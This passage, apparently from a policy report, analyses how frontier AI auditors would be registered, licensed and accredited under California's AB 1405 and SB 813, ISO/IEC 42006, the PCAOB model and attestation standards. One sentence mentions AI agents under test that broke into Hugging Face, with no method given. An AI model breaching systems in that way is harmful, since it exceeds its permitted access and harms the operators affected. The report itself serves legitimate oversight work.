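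That order is sensible, because an exam is of little use until someone has decided what it should test, but it is slow compared with the American timetable. For a frontier audit, the description of skills would have to set separate requirements for the person who leads the audit and for the specialists who test models or judge particular threats. A single list for everyone would either exclude a virologist who doesn't know how to sample records or admit an accountant who can't tell whether a virologist's conclusions are right.

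## Registering and licensing auditors

From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a state registry before selling certain AI audits in California. AB 1405, the law that creates the registry, doesn't require the state to test an auditor's skill before listing it. A companion law, SB 813, offers auditors that can show expertise a voluntary status as independent verification organizations (IVOs). In November 2026 a state report recommended making that status a compulsory licence.

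### Joining the registry

Under the final text of AB 1405 on CalMatters, an auditor registers by paying an annual fee and giving California's Government Operations Agency the following:

- its business name and contact details;
- a list of the California laws or regulations under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words;
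- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

The agency publishes this information, except for trade secrets the auditor has reasonably redacted, and issues a registration number. AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to check the filing and gives it no express ground for refusing a complete one. The auditor must list any certificates it holds, but it doesn't need any to register. The hypothetical certification body from earlier, which had never worked with a specialist in frontier model safety, could register just by describing its business accurately.

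But it would break the law if it then audited a frontier developer without bringing in such specialists. A registered auditor must assign people who "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills for the job, including any specialised expertise. This clause is better drafted than the Illinois one because it covers the people on the audit rather than the firm's hiring history. But the auditor decides whether its team is good enough, and the state would find out only afterwards if that decision was wrong. The agency can adopt further professional standards on competence, so it could add a real test later.

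Registered auditors must display their number on all advertising for these audits. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement, but only on its own website. A customer who sees just the advertisement will therefore see an official number and no disclaimer.

The fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. For the July 2025 version of the bill, the agency put that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis. If fees covered all of it and 200 auditors registered, each would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for an accounting firm but might matter to a five-person evaluator. The agency can charge less if the Legislature makes up the difference.

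### Which audits need a registered auditor

The ban applies to a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so it covers audits of many companies besides frontier developers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes another new Californian law, SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate chatbots. Those audits probably count too, so a registration number won't show whether an auditor knows about children's use of chatbots or about biological weapons.

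Model testing is harder to classify. An evaluator who measures only whether a model can help a novice make a weapon is not assessing a control. But the evaluator in the running example also tested the developer's filters, which are a control. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a framework promises that the filters will stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, then working filters are arguably necessary for compliance with state law. From 2029, that evaluator might have to register before repeating the test. It could argue that a test isn't an "audit", which the law doesn't define, but registering would be safer.

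### Reports, complaints and removal

The auditor's report must give the scope and results of the audit with supporting documentation and state whether the developer followed its own safety standards. The auditor must also disclose what it didn't assess and sign and date a statement that it followed AB 1405. The auditor must keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years.

Any individual can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate but doesn't have to. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal. From 2029 a removed auditor can't lawfully sell covered audits, so removal will have much the same effect as losing a licence.

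AB 1405 provides for investigations after a complaint but not for routine inspections, and few people will be in a position to complain. The auditor has to give its report only to the developer, so the people best placed to spot careless work are the auditor's staff and the developer's staff. The law protects the auditor's employees if they report a violation, but a developer has no reason to object to an undeservedly good report.

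This procedure also covers only registered auditors. AB 1405 sets no penalty of its own for someone who sells audits without registering, although the attorney general could probably sue under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

Licensed accountants must register like other auditors, but AB 1405 treats those who follow their own profession's rules as meeting its requirements on report contents, competence and independence. If the agency concludes that an accountant has violated AB 1405, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

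The board has long disciplined accountants, but it would struggle with some of these cases. If an accounting firm's biologist approved a badly designed weapons test, the board would need someone who could recognise the mistake. The text also leaves unclear whether the agency could remove the firm from the AI registry if the board found no fault.

### Becoming an independent verification organization

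To become an IVO, an auditor must convince the agency that it is competent. The final text of SB 813 on GovBuddy requires applicants to submit their qualifications, evidence that they meet the agency's criteria, the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and any documents the agency needs to verify the application.

The agency has not yet written the criteria. It must at least consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics and methods for doing so, has people with "sufficient technical expertise", and can stay independent. "Sufficient" is no more precise here than in New York's S. 10373, but in both cases a public body has to decide what it means.

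The criteria concern an AI system or model "in operation". Read narrowly, they do not cover the ability to assess a model still in development, yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still being tested. The agency can add this ability to the criteria because the statutory list is only a minimum.

The agency must set up working groups to help write the criteria, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers will therefore have a say in who is fit to audit them. They know their systems best, and rivals may keep one another in check, but all of them would benefit from criteria that an undemanding auditor could meet.

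SB 813 also requires a procedure for suspending or terminating a designation. The agency must be able to consider:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

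Cybersecurity could be a problem for small evaluators. The agency will have to decide whether to treat incidents like the two that METR disclosed in 2026 as lapses or to count their disclosure in an IVO's favour. Evaluators will disclose less if the agency punishes them for it.

An IVO reports to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must cover changes to the information in its application. If an IVO lost its only biologist in February, the agency might not learn of it until the following winter, unless the agency requires earlier notice. IVOs can redact these reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

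SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, though an audit may carry some weight if someone later sues the developer. The bill also doesn't expressly require an IVO to join the AB 1405 registry, but an IVO that conducts covered audits from 2029 will need to join.

### When the system opens

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing both laws, Governor Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026):

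| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the application rules and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the registry and complaints page, and set fees | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Begin issuing numbers and publishing filings | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

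Law firms' summaries can mislead on these dates. One on Mondaq gives two deadlines for the registry, 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. Under the order, the deadline is 1 December, and the May date applies only to IVOs.

Registration should therefore be open but optional for 13 months before the ban begins. The agency could use that time to read the first operating procedures and see which standards auditors cite.

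The order's earlier dates are less secure than the statutory ones. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state, and both of its 2027 deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, could change them. The May deadline is only for publishing the criteria. Neither SB 813 nor the order sets a deadline for the agency to decide on the first applications, so a developer that wants to hire an IVO in 2027 may not find one.

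### Does an Illinois audit count in California?

Suppose an auditor from Chicago goes to San Francisco to audit a developer under the Illinois law. In 2028, the first year of those audits, it won't need to register in California, because the ban starts in 2029. Whether it will need to register after that is uncertain.

AB 1405 covers audits of controls that are necessary for compliance with "state law" but doesn't define the term. In a California statute, it most naturally means California law. The registration form, on which auditors list the "California laws or regulations" under which they work, supports this reading. The Chicago auditor could therefore argue that it is checking compliance only with Illinois law.

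But Illinois and California both require large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If a developer uses one framework and one set of controls for both states, an auditor who examines them for Illinois also examines the controls that California requires. The definition depends on what the controls are needed for, not on which state ordered the audit. This argument seems stronger on the wording alone.

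The auditor has another possible defence, because AB 1405 must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required by another statute that becomes operative before the "effective dates" of AB 1405. Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028. The exemption may protect the Illinois audit if the effective date is the start of the ban in 2029, but probably does not if it is the day AB 1405 became part of Californian law, normally 1 January 2027 for a law passed in 2026. A court might also decide that "any other statute" means any other Californian statute, which would exclude the Illinois audit.

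The agency could settle these questions in a regulation. Until it does, the Chicago auditor would be wise to register by the end of 2028 and plan the audit to satisfy both laws. The auditor would have to pay the fee and file the paperwork, but the harder requirements would be keeping its records for ten years and following California's limits on using the developer's former staff.

### Should the standards have come first?

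At a committee hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors. Its representative said a registry without clear standards would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal. The Business Software Alliance made a similar objection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also recorded opposition from TechCA, an industry association.

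At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, compared the bill to the rules behind audited financial statements and said businesses could not work without them. He called the bill "a good first step". CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that when Newsom signed the bill, its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework".

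The comparison with financial statements supports the Chamber's position more than the Coalition's. Readers trust financial statements partly because accountants agree on what they must contain and how to check them, and AI auditors have no such agreement yet. Bauer-Kahan's point is stronger, but it supports having outside auditors and doesn't show that a list of untested ones is useful.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards. One would have covered minimum compliance with Californian law, and the other, more demanding set would have reflected the best safety practice. The committee described IVOs as "super-auditors" able to assess work against the second set. The final law has no commission, and the agency only has to identify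 and consider standards written by others. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only to the extent that appropriate ones are available.

The Chamber was right that a number on an advertisement can suggest quality that nobody has checked. But companies can already hire AI auditors, and waiting for complete standards would leave the state with no list of who they are or what methods they use. The final timetable also partly answers the objection. An earlier draft would have required auditors to enrol from January 2027, and the ban now starts two years later. Under Newsom's order, the criteria for IVOs should appear seven months before the registry opens, so ordinary auditors will at least be able to see the higher standards the state sets for IVOs.

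### The recommendation to license auditors

Newsom's order also asked the agency to advise, with help from outside experts, on going further. It asked about placing IVOs inside developers' laboratories, having them verify the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and having them regularly test a "kill switch" for frontier models.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in mid-November. Under its main proposal on verification, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The governor's summary applies the standards to all AI companies, while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns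 of dangerous AI models* mentions only major developers of advanced models. The difference would greatly affect how many auditors California needs.

Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. Access to those findings would correct the main weakness of AB 1405, because officials could see poor work without waiting for a complaint. The state could also revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

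Staffing would be the hard part of continuous assessment. If each of eight developers needed two projects a year the size of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI (roughly 3,800 hours), the work would take about 61,000 hours a year, or 38 full-time experts. That is more than METR's whole technical staff. California could start with the stages where a mistake would do the most damage, such as the first internal use of a new model, and add others as the field grows.

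The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud computing initiative, rather than to the officials who license the auditors. The surcharge would create a bad incentive by making longer audits slightly more expensive, but even 10 percent on a $1.6 million audit would be trivial for these developers.

None of this is binding until the Legislature acts, and members could introduce bills only from 7 December 2026. Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). However, in the statement CalMatters quotes, he promises to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law" and does not mention licensing auditors. Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent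 evaluation but did not endorse a licence.

### Other possible gatekeepers

Bodies other than a state agency could also decide who audits frontier developers. The table compares the laws and proposals with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

| System | Who tests competence | Who pays the auditor | Who can remove the auditor |
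|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, in practice | The developer | No public body |
| AB 1405 registry | Nobody before entry | The audited company | The state agency, with the accountancy board for accountants |
| SB 813 designation | The state agency | Usually the developer | The state agency, which can end the designation |
| November 2026 report | The state | The developer | The state |
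| New York's S. 10373, from 2029 | The state office that runs the RAISE Act | The developer | The same office |
| PCAOB | State boards license accountants, and the PCAOB inspects their audits | The audited company | The PCAOB |

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act as introduced, states could not impose new audit obligations on developers, which would apparently block California's proposal for compulsory verification. The registry would probably be less likely to be blocked, because it places duties on auditors and does not require developers to be audited.

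Under Representative Gottheimer's bill, the National Security Agency would conduct the pre-release reviews itself, so no private evaluator would need a license for them, and the developer would have no say in who did the work. The agency could see classified intelligence about attackers, but the public would probably learn little about its methods.

Whoever pays evaluators could also exclude careless ones, even with no power over licences. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse, and its Caroline Siegel-Singh has suggested a common fund, whose manager could refuse to pay a careless evaluator. This would work only if developers had to use the fund, since otherwise they could hire the rejected evaluator themselves.

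### What an inspector of auditors would add

The PCAOB is the best model for catching careless auditors. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, whose auditors had approved misleading accounts. Firms must register with it before they can audit a listed company, and registration involves no exam there either. Its influence comes from the inspections and penalties that follow registration. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The PCAOB can then fine a firm, bar individuals or revoke the firm's registration. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for most of this, so the PCAOB doesn't depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects.

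The PCAOB reported that in 39 percent of the audits it inspected in 2024, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 percent a year earlier. Inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a failing audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, these firms employ licensed professionals who follow detailed standards and expect inspections, so it would be optimistic to expect better work from AI auditors who have no licenses, standards or inspections.

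California law already provides some of what an inspector of auditors would need. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, and the agency can adopt regulations. The agency would still need clear authority to examine that evidence without a complaint, which the Legislature could add with a short amendment.

Having inspectors recheck a tenth of the audit work would cost about $1.3 million a year, well below the agency's estimate for running the July 2025 version of the registry. This assumes eight developers, 4,000 hours per audit and a rate of $400 an hour. The rechecking would take 3,200 hours a year, or two full-time experts. Two people couldn't cover biology, hacking, loss of control and evaluation methods, so the agency would do better to hire several specialists for a few weeks each. It would also have to keep them from rechecking any audit they had worked on, which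 is hard in a field this small.

The PCAOB also started with an advantage that California lacks, because it could adopt the accounting profession's existing standards and revise them later. An inspector of AI auditors could confirm that an auditor had tested the released version of a model, or had kept its records. But until someone writes standards for the technical work, the inspector would have trouble proving that an audit was inadequate if the auditor simply disagreed about how much testing was enough.

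## Accrediting certification bodies: ISO/IEC 42006 and its limits

National accreditors already inspect certification bodies against standards, and since July 2025 an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set extra rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. This partly answers the question of who audits the AI auditors, which Schellman's chief executive raised about the White House accord. The answer is only partial because accreditors assess whether a certifier can check a company's procedures, and a frontier audit also needs people who can judge the technical work.

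### Who checks whom

| Who checks | Whom they check | What they look at | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditors from other countries | A national accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States | Whether it assesses certifiers competently and fairly | Normally every four years |
| The national accreditor | A certification body | Its staff, procedures, client files and live audits | At least every two years and often yearly, with a full reassessment within five |
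| The certification body | A company | Whether its management system meets the standard | Every year, with a full audit every three years |

Accreditors that pass the first check recognise one another's work, so a customer in Japan can rely on a certificate backed by the British accreditor. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories, ILAC, used to run this system. Both ceased operations on 1 January 2026 and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated succeeded them, according to a notice on IAF's *Transition Period for ISO/IEC 17024* (2012). ControlCase, an American certifier, still cited the IAF and ILAC arrangements when it announced its accreditation in August 2026.

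Accreditation is voluntary, so a certifier can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it. California only asks auditors on its registry to list any accreditations they hold. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore look for the accreditor's mark and confirm it in the accreditor's directory.

### The three standards

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems, choose controls, and record its choice in a statement of applicability. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

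ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for certifiers. It requires, for instance, that the people who decide whether to grant a certificate are not the ones who carried out the audit.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. According to its introduction (ISO/IEC, 2025), accreditors can use it to assess the minimum competence of a certifier's staff. The full standard has to be bought, but India's accreditor, NABCB, reproduces most of its clauses, alongside those of ISO/IEC 17021-1, in a checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

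### What 42006 demands of auditors

The competence rules are much more exact than those in the American laws. Each auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the last five years.

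A team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits, under an experienced auditor who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few auditors had that experience when ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so three audits under the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 are accepted instead until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication.

The team as a whole must understand machine learning, data quality, bias and risk assessment, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Illinois has no competence requirements this specific.

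However, none of this requires knowledge of catastrophic risks. A certifier must define the "technical areas" its team has to cover, and the standard's examples are fields such as computer vision and natural language processing, and applications such as fraud detection and healthcare. A certifier could classify a frontier developer under natural language processing and send auditors who know nothing about biological weapons. An accreditor could insist on such knowledge, because each auditor must know the risks of the client's business sector, but the standard doesn't oblige it to.

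The rules also limit some of the best-informed people to a minor role. A biologist who has spent ten years designing weapons tests would not qualify as an auditor if she had never worked in IT or audited a management system. She could join an audit as a technical expert, but NABCB's checklist bars technical experts from acting as auditors and requires an auditor to accompany them.

ISO/IEC 42006 has strict impartiality rules. A certifier can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and can't carry out their internal audits under another name, such as "inspection". It may point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions. That restriction could be a problem for a certifier that wanted to combine a certification audit with an Illinois audit, since the Illinois report must include any recommendations for improving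 compliance. Keeping the recommendations general would be safest.

Certifiers also can't outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits, although they can contract with individuals. For example, a certifier could contract with a researcher from SecureBio but couldn't give SecureBio part of the audit. This keeps responsibility with the certifier, but the researcher loses access to the equipment and colleagues that make an evaluator's staff effective.

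The standard sensibly requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold any relevant records, source code or data. If the certifier can't audit the system properly without that material, it must tell the client that the audit can't take place until they agree on access.

### How long the audit takes

Certifiers calculate audit time mainly from the number of people who work on AI. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, starts with the number of staff involved in the AI life cycle, then applies percentage adjustments for factors such as complex systems, high-risk uses and outside suppliers. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the American audit firm Sensiba, gives a table of starting values that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006.

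Suppose a developer certifies one department with 120 full-time staff and 60 half-time contractors. The contractors count as 30 full-time people, so the headcount is 150. The department builds models and also uses AI tools in its own work, which puts it in the category for clients with multiple roles. For 126 to 175 people in that category, Sensiba's table gives 17.5 auditor days. If the adjustments add 20 percent, which is an assumption, the calculation is:

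17.5 days × 1.2 = 21 days for the first audit

Annual surveillance audits take a third as long as the initial audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The developer would therefore get 21 days of auditing initially and seven in each of the two surveillance audits, or 35 days over three years.

At eight hours a day, the first audit takes 168 hours. The central estimate for an Illinois audit in the earlier staffing calculation was 4,000 hours a year. Even if that estimate is several times too high, an auditor couldn't do the Illinois work in the time allotted for a certificate.

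Headcount is also a poor measure of danger. A 150-person laboratory that trains a frontier model starts with the same baseline audit time as a 150-person company that builds shopping assistants, and only the percentage adjustments separate them. If a developer gives more of its research to AI agents and has fewer people to count, its baseline audit could get shorter even though its staff see less of what the systems are doing.

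It is also unclear whether technical experts' time counts towards the duration of the audit. 17021-1 excludes it, but 42006 describes its audit times as covering the team "and potential technical experts on site". If it counts, three days with a biologist could leave only 18 for everyone else. Accreditors should insist that certification bodies exclude it.

### How a certifier gains accreditation

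Suppose the certification body in the earlier example, which has issued 60 certificates but has never worked with safety specialists, was unaccredited when it issued them and now applies for accreditation.

The accreditor begins with a document review. On NABCB's form, the certifier lists which of its own documents and clauses address each requirement, and assessors mark each entry yes or no and add comments. The form has space for two rounds of responses. A certifier can pass this stage with good written procedures even if nobody follows them.

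The office assessment is harder to pass with good paperwork alone, because assessors visit the certifier, interview staff and examine files. They might choose five of the 60 clients and check how the certifier calculated the audit time, whether each auditor really had a year of AI experience, and whether someone outside the audit team made the certification decision.

In a **witnessed audit**, the accreditor's assessors watch the certifier's team audit a real client, which has no equivalent in California's registration process. If a manager tells the team that staff tested a system before release, the assessors can see whether anybody asks for the test record. But the client might be a retailer with a customer service chatbot, in which case the accreditor would learn little about how the same team would cope with a frontier developer.

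After granting accreditation, the accreditor keeps the certifier under **surveillance**, with further office visits and witnessed audits, and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

### Accredited certifiers and transition dates

ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, and its parent organisation, ANSI, soon reported 15 applicants (*ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*). By late 2026 at least seven certifiers had announced accreditation from ANAB or UKAS, and the full number is probably higher. ANAB has accredited DEKRA (*International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001*, 2025), DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and ControlCase. UKAS accredited BSI (2025) first, then LRQA and ISOQAR (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation for AI management*, 2026). BSI now also holds accreditation from ANAB and the Dutch accreditor (BSI, 2026). UKAS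 has finished its pilot and now handles new applications routinely (UKAS, *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*).

There seems to be no single international deadline for moving to 42006. IAF (2025) reported that Canada's accreditor used a draft of the standard for its first certifier, began moving that certifier to the final text, and assesses all later applicants against the final text. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists 42006 among its requirements, and the criteria of NABCB (2026) also include it. The standard itself sets the only date that applies to every certifier. From January 2028, audit team leaders can no longer substitute ISO/IEC 27001 audits for the ISO/IEC 42001 audits they need, though 27001 audits still count as general auditing experience.

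### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had issued it an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 was published six months later, so the original audit had to meet only the general competence rules. Certificates last three years, so this one should come up for renewal around the time of the first Illinois audits.

An audit of this kind has two stages. In the first, the certifier reads the company's documents and decides whether the company is ready, which usually involves a two-day visit, according to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. In the second, the certifier checks whether the management system works and whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. The second stage overlaps with a framework audit if the company has made its framework part of the management system.

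The hypothetical developer from the first section shows how far the overlap goes. If the certifier sampled the third model, it would find that staff ran the weapons test six days after release, and it would have to classify the fault as minor or major. For a minor fault, the certifier need only accept the developer's plan to fix it before granting a certificate. For a major one, it must verify the correction, and if it can't do so within six months of the second stage, it must repeat that stage. Either way, the developer could receive the same certificate as a company that had tested every model on time.

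The developer's 50 percent threshold would get less scrutiny. The certifier would check that the developer had set a criterion, applied it and reviewed it. Under 42006 the certifier must also check that the developer has identified the necessary controls based on its risk assessment, so the certifier should object if the developer rated a danger as severe and did nothing about it. But if the assessment underrates a danger, the controls will look adequate, and only somebody who understands the danger is likely to notice the mistake.

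A certificate may also cover less of the company than readers assume. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the certified "organisation" can be a single department. A developer might certify the teams that run its public products and leave out the researchers who use unreleased models. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, but the developer proposes which systems to include. The certifier must disclose the scope to anyone who asks, but the audit report stays confidential.

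Certification doesn't cover a developer's legal compliance or its models. According to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. Certificates must also include a warning that they don't authorise the labelling of products. Anthropic can truthfully say that its management system is certified, but it can't present Claude as a certified model.

### Other kinds of accreditation

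Accreditors also assess organisations that test, inspect, verify claims and certify products. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a European technical report that covers all these activities for AI.

| Standard | What the accredited body does | Example for a frontier developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspects something, partly by professional judgement | Examining whether the monitoring of internal models is working | Shows the position at the time of the visit |
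| ISO/IEC 17025 | Tests or calibrates | Sending 400 dangerous requests to a model's filters | Needs a sound test method |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifies products, processes or services | Certifying one version of a model | A new version may need a new certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Verifies or validates claims | Checking the claim "we kept our testing commitments in 2028" | Needs a scheme with detailed rules |

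ISO/IEC 17029 fits a framework audit best. Such an audit starts with a claim about what the developer did, and the auditor looks for evidence that the claim is true. Organisations that check companies' greenhouse gas reports already work under this standard. Somebody would still have to write a scheme for frontier frameworks that sets out how much evidence to collect, which specialists to involve and what counts as a material error.

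Verification would work better alongside an accredited testing laboratory, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. If such a laboratory tested the filters in the running example, the verifier could see from its report that the missed target was unlikely to be due to chance, and could concentrate on whether the laboratory had used a fair set of requests.

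Inspection is the next best choice because it allows for professional judgement where requirements are general. A new edition of the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, appeared on 27 March 2026 with a three-year transition, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. An evaluator seeking this accreditation should therefore prepare for the new edition from the start.

Product certification is the least suitable option for now because there are no agreed criteria that a frontier model must meet to be certified as safe. If such criteria are agreed, a product certification scheme could rely on a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of checking its management system again, as the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 suggests.

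### The AI Act's notified bodies

The EU has its own approved assessors, called notified bodies, which member states designate to assess certain products before companies sell them. Under the AI Act, notified bodies assess some high-risk AI systems, including certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. They can examine the provider's quality management system as well as its technical documents. BSI, for example, quotes €2,390 a day to check a quality management system against Article 17 of the Act, and takes an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account when deciding how long the assessment will last.

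The Act leaves general-purpose models to the AI Office, not to notified bodies. Their work comes from European product safety law, in which an assessor checks a product for a stated purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. If a company built a diagnostic tool on a frontier model, a notified body might assess the tool, but it wouldn't examine whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

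### Could accreditation cover frontier work?

Canada's accreditor has made a good case for building on the existing system. According to IAF, it concluded from its early work that ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general, and that higher-risk uses need additional schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules. Forestry and food safety already have such schemes. They leave auditors less room to interpret the standard and give assessors specific criteria to check when they witness an audit.

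ISO/IEC 42006 allows for a scheme with stricter requirements for frontier audits, because certifiers must apply any extra competence requirements in a scheme that incorporates ISO/IEC 42001. A frontier scheme could require a specialist for each catastrophic risk, set a minimum sample of releases, and require the audit team to confirm that the tested model was the one the developer released. Accreditors already know how to inspect files, watch audits and remove poor performers, and California or New York would otherwise have to build that capacity from nothing.

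The objection is that accreditors would be approving work they don't understand. An assessor watching a frontier audit might see the team interview the right people and file the right records, but miss that the team's biologist had accepted a weak test. A cautionary example comes from medicine, where a certifier had approved the quality system of a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Another concern is that the company pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor.

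The objection is right about ISO/IEC 42006 in its present form. An auditor with one year of AI experience, on a team that has 21 days, can't judge whether a developer has controlled catastrophic risks, and an accreditor's mark on the certificate might persuade readers that someone has made that judgement. The objection is less convincing against accreditation in general. Accreditors of medical laboratories borrow practising specialists as assessors instead of employing experts in every disease. For frontier AI, however, such specialists are scarce.

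A frontier scheme would also have trouble getting started. Suppose eight developers divide their audits equally among four certifiers, and the scheme copies the rule that a team leader must have taken part in three audits of the same kind. Each certifier would do two audits a year, so even someone who took part in all of its audits would not qualify until the second year. The scheme would need a temporary exception, like the one for information security audits. It would do better to count work on outside evaluations of frontier models than more audits of ordinary companies, since most certifiers lack knowledge of the models.

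Accreditation could begin with fewer experts if it followed the approach used for laboratories. Accredited laboratories take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their results. An organiser could do the same with the hidden-ability exam suggested earlier for individuals, by giving several evaluators the same model. Specialists would have to prepare the model, but the accreditor could then identify a weak evaluator from the results without judging every step of its method. Accreditation for one such test would cover very little of a framework audit, but within that scope it would be evidence of technical skill, unlike a certifier's accreditation under 42006.

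## Deciding whether an assurance engagement can be accepted

A competent, independent and accredited auditor may still have to turn down a frontier audit. Professional standards forbid accountants from signing an assurance opinion unless the engagement meets certain conditions. For a frontier developer, the hardest condition to meet is that its promises be clear enough for an outsider to check.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues the American attestation standards, whose sections carry the prefix AT-C. Accountants apply these sections in layers, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. AT-C 105 covers every engagement. A second section covers the type of service, such as AT-C 205 for examinations, which give reasonable assurance. A third layer adds rules for particular subjects, including AT-C 315 on compliance. An accountant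 reporting on a developer's compliance with the Illinois law would probably use all three sections.

The international counterpart is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). AT-C 105 and 205 were based on it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*, so the two sets of rules have similar tests for accepting work.

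### The conditions for acceptance

Suppose the hypothetical developer from the first section, which tested its third model six days late, asks an accounting firm for an opinion on whether it kept its framework's commitments during the year. The practitioner, meaning the person or firm that will sign, has to establish several things first:

- A responsible party answers for the conduct under examination. Here that is the developer's management.
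- The subject matter is appropriate. The subject matter is whatever the practitioner measures, in this case how the company tested and released its models. "The company's attitude to safety" would probably fail because nobody could measure it consistently.
- Suitable criteria exist, and the report's readers can see them. Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the subject matter, such as the promise to test before release.
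- The practitioner expects to get the evidence needed to support a conclusion.
- The conclusion will appear in a written report.

*Attestation Engagement Reports A20-238x*, a study aid from CPA Exam Coach, also lists independence among the American preconditions. The IAASB covers independence in its ethical rules and also requires the engagement to have a rational purpose. A limited assurance engagement, for example, must be likely to raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount.

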